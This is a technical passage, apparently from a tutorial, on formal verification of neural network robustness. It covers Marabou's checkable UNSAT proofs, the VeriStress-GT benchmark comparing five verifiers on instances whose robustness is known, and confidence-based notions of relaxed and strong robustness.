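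Unlike a SAT answer, an UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to run, so Marabou can write a proof for a separate program to check. The proof records how Marabou split the problem and why each final case is impossible. The constraints left in each case are linear, so a list of multipliers can show that the case is impossible. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a false statement.

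For the example network at ε = 0.4, the proof could consist of four cases:

| Active units | Constraints to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | h1 + h2 ≥ 1, h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | 0 ≥ 1 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 0.4, x2 ≤ 0.4 | 0.8 ≥ 1 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 0.4, −x2 ≤ 0.4 | 0.8 ≥ 1 |
| both | 2·x1 ≥ 1, twice x1 ≤ 0.4 | 0.8 ≥ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and redoes the sums. It doesn't need to search, so it can be a much smaller program than Marabou and use the exact fractions that were too slow for Reluplex.

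Besides the splits, a proof contains the bounds that Marabou deduced. For example, it may have deduced that h1 is at most 0.8 because z1 is at most 0.8. Adding linear constraints can't justify a step through a ReLU, so the proof needs a separate entry for it. None of the four cases above uses this bound, so the proof is still valid without that entry. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shrinks proofs by removing unused deductions, which saves storage and reduces the work of checking.

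A checked proof protects against errors in Marabou's search, but not against mistakes in translating the network into constraints. It still applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so for a tampered network like those above, the proof could be correct even if the deployed network misclassified almost every image.

### Networks whose stable radius is known in advance

Another way to find errors is to give verifiers problems whose answers are already known. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, introduce VeriStress-GT, a set of methods for constructing such problems. Three of them are:

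- **Known radius.** A MILP solver computes the stable radius of a small network, and the test ball is slightly smaller, up to 99.99% of that radius.
- **Paired units.** Two ReLU units receive 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x, which can't both be negative. Score A is the larger of the two outputs and score B is 0, so A always wins by at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately allows both to be 0 and can't prove this without further work.
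- **Flattened input.** The first layers send the whole ball to a single point, so the prediction can't change, however large the rest of the network is.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances, with ten minutes per instance and no GPU.

| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
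| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerance, the small amount by which a solver lets a constraint be violated. On the example network, a ball with 99.9% of the stable radius has ε = 0.4995, and score B reaches 0.999. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 would count this as a tie with A and return SAT. This makes the stable radius look smaller than it is, which is safer than making it look larger.

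Some labels are more reliable than others. The labels for the known-radius instances depend on a MILP solver, which has a tolerance, so a label could be wrong when the ball almost reaches the decision boundary. For 22 instances with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked robustness by searching for a boundary crossing from 50 random starting points, which gives strong evidence but not a proof.

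They found a more serious error in a separate test with balls larger than the stable radius, where the right answer is SAT. One popular verifier sometimes returned UNSAT because its MILP stage checked the rival classes in turn but returned only the last result. If the first rival could win and the last could not, the verifier certified a ball that contained a counterexample. Its developers have since fixed the error. Proof checking could have caught it, because the proof would have lacked a contradiction for the first rival.

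Which verifier solved the most instances also depended on the construction. NeuralSAT solved 27 of the 31 known-radius instances, nnenum solved 24, and PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou solved 19 each. PyRAT solved all 14 instances with paired units, α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT 6, Marabou 2 and nnenum none.

### Ignoring counterexamples with low confidence

Even a correct proof for the deployed network may not address what a user needs to know. Standard robustness counts every change of class as a failure, no matter how unsure the network is about the new class. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define relaxed robustness, which allows the class to change if the network's confidence in the new class is below a threshold. Confidence here is the softmax value, which turns the scores into percentages that add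 up to 100:

confidence in class t = 100 · e^(score of t) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

For two CIFAR-10 photographs, changes of up to 16/255 per pixel can alter the network's prediction, but never to a class with 80% confidence or more. The network classifies one of them as a horse with 85.64% confidence and, after a small change, as a deer with 24.13% confidence. Two examples are too few to tell how common such cases are.

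Softmax isn't linear, so Afzal and colleagues replace it with a condition on the gap between the two highest scores. If the gap is less than ln 4, or about 1.39, the confidence is below 80%. They build the condition into extra ReLU layers at the end of the network so that existing verifiers can check it. A proof for the extended network also proves relaxed robustness. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, the definition of relaxed robustness may still allow it, because with ten classes a gap of ln 4 guarantees a confidence of only about 31%.

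On the example network at (0, 0), the stable radius is 0.5, while the relaxed property with an 80% threshold holds for every ε below 1.19. Inputs between these two radii include (1, 0), where the network predicts B with 73% confidence.

The larger radius is useful if the system rejects predictions below 80% or passes them to a person, because then no perturbation in the ball can make it act on a different class. A system that always acts on the highest score will act on B at (1, 0) despite the certificate. However, a system with the 80% threshold would not act on the original input either, because the network's confidence in A at (0, 0) is also 73%.

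The relaxed radius also depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the predicted class. Dividing both scores of the example network by 10 leaves every prediction the same but raises the relaxed radius from 1.19 to 7.43, because the network is now less confident everywhere. Trained networks can also have low confidence. One of Afzal and colleagues' digit classifiers correctly recognises a 4 with only 23.56% confidence, and a small change to the image makes it predict a 9 with 21.18%. This counterexample would not count under an 80% threshold, even though the network is almost as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one.

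The opposite problem occurs when the predicted class stays the same but the confidence drops sharply. For one photograph of a ship, a change of up to 16/255 per pixel lowered the confidence from 96.17% to 22.21% without changing the class. Afzal and colleagues' definition of strong robustness rules this out by requiring the confidence in the original class to stay above a threshold. If the example network must keep at least 60% confidence in A, the largest safe radius at (0, 0) falls from 0.5 to about 0.3.
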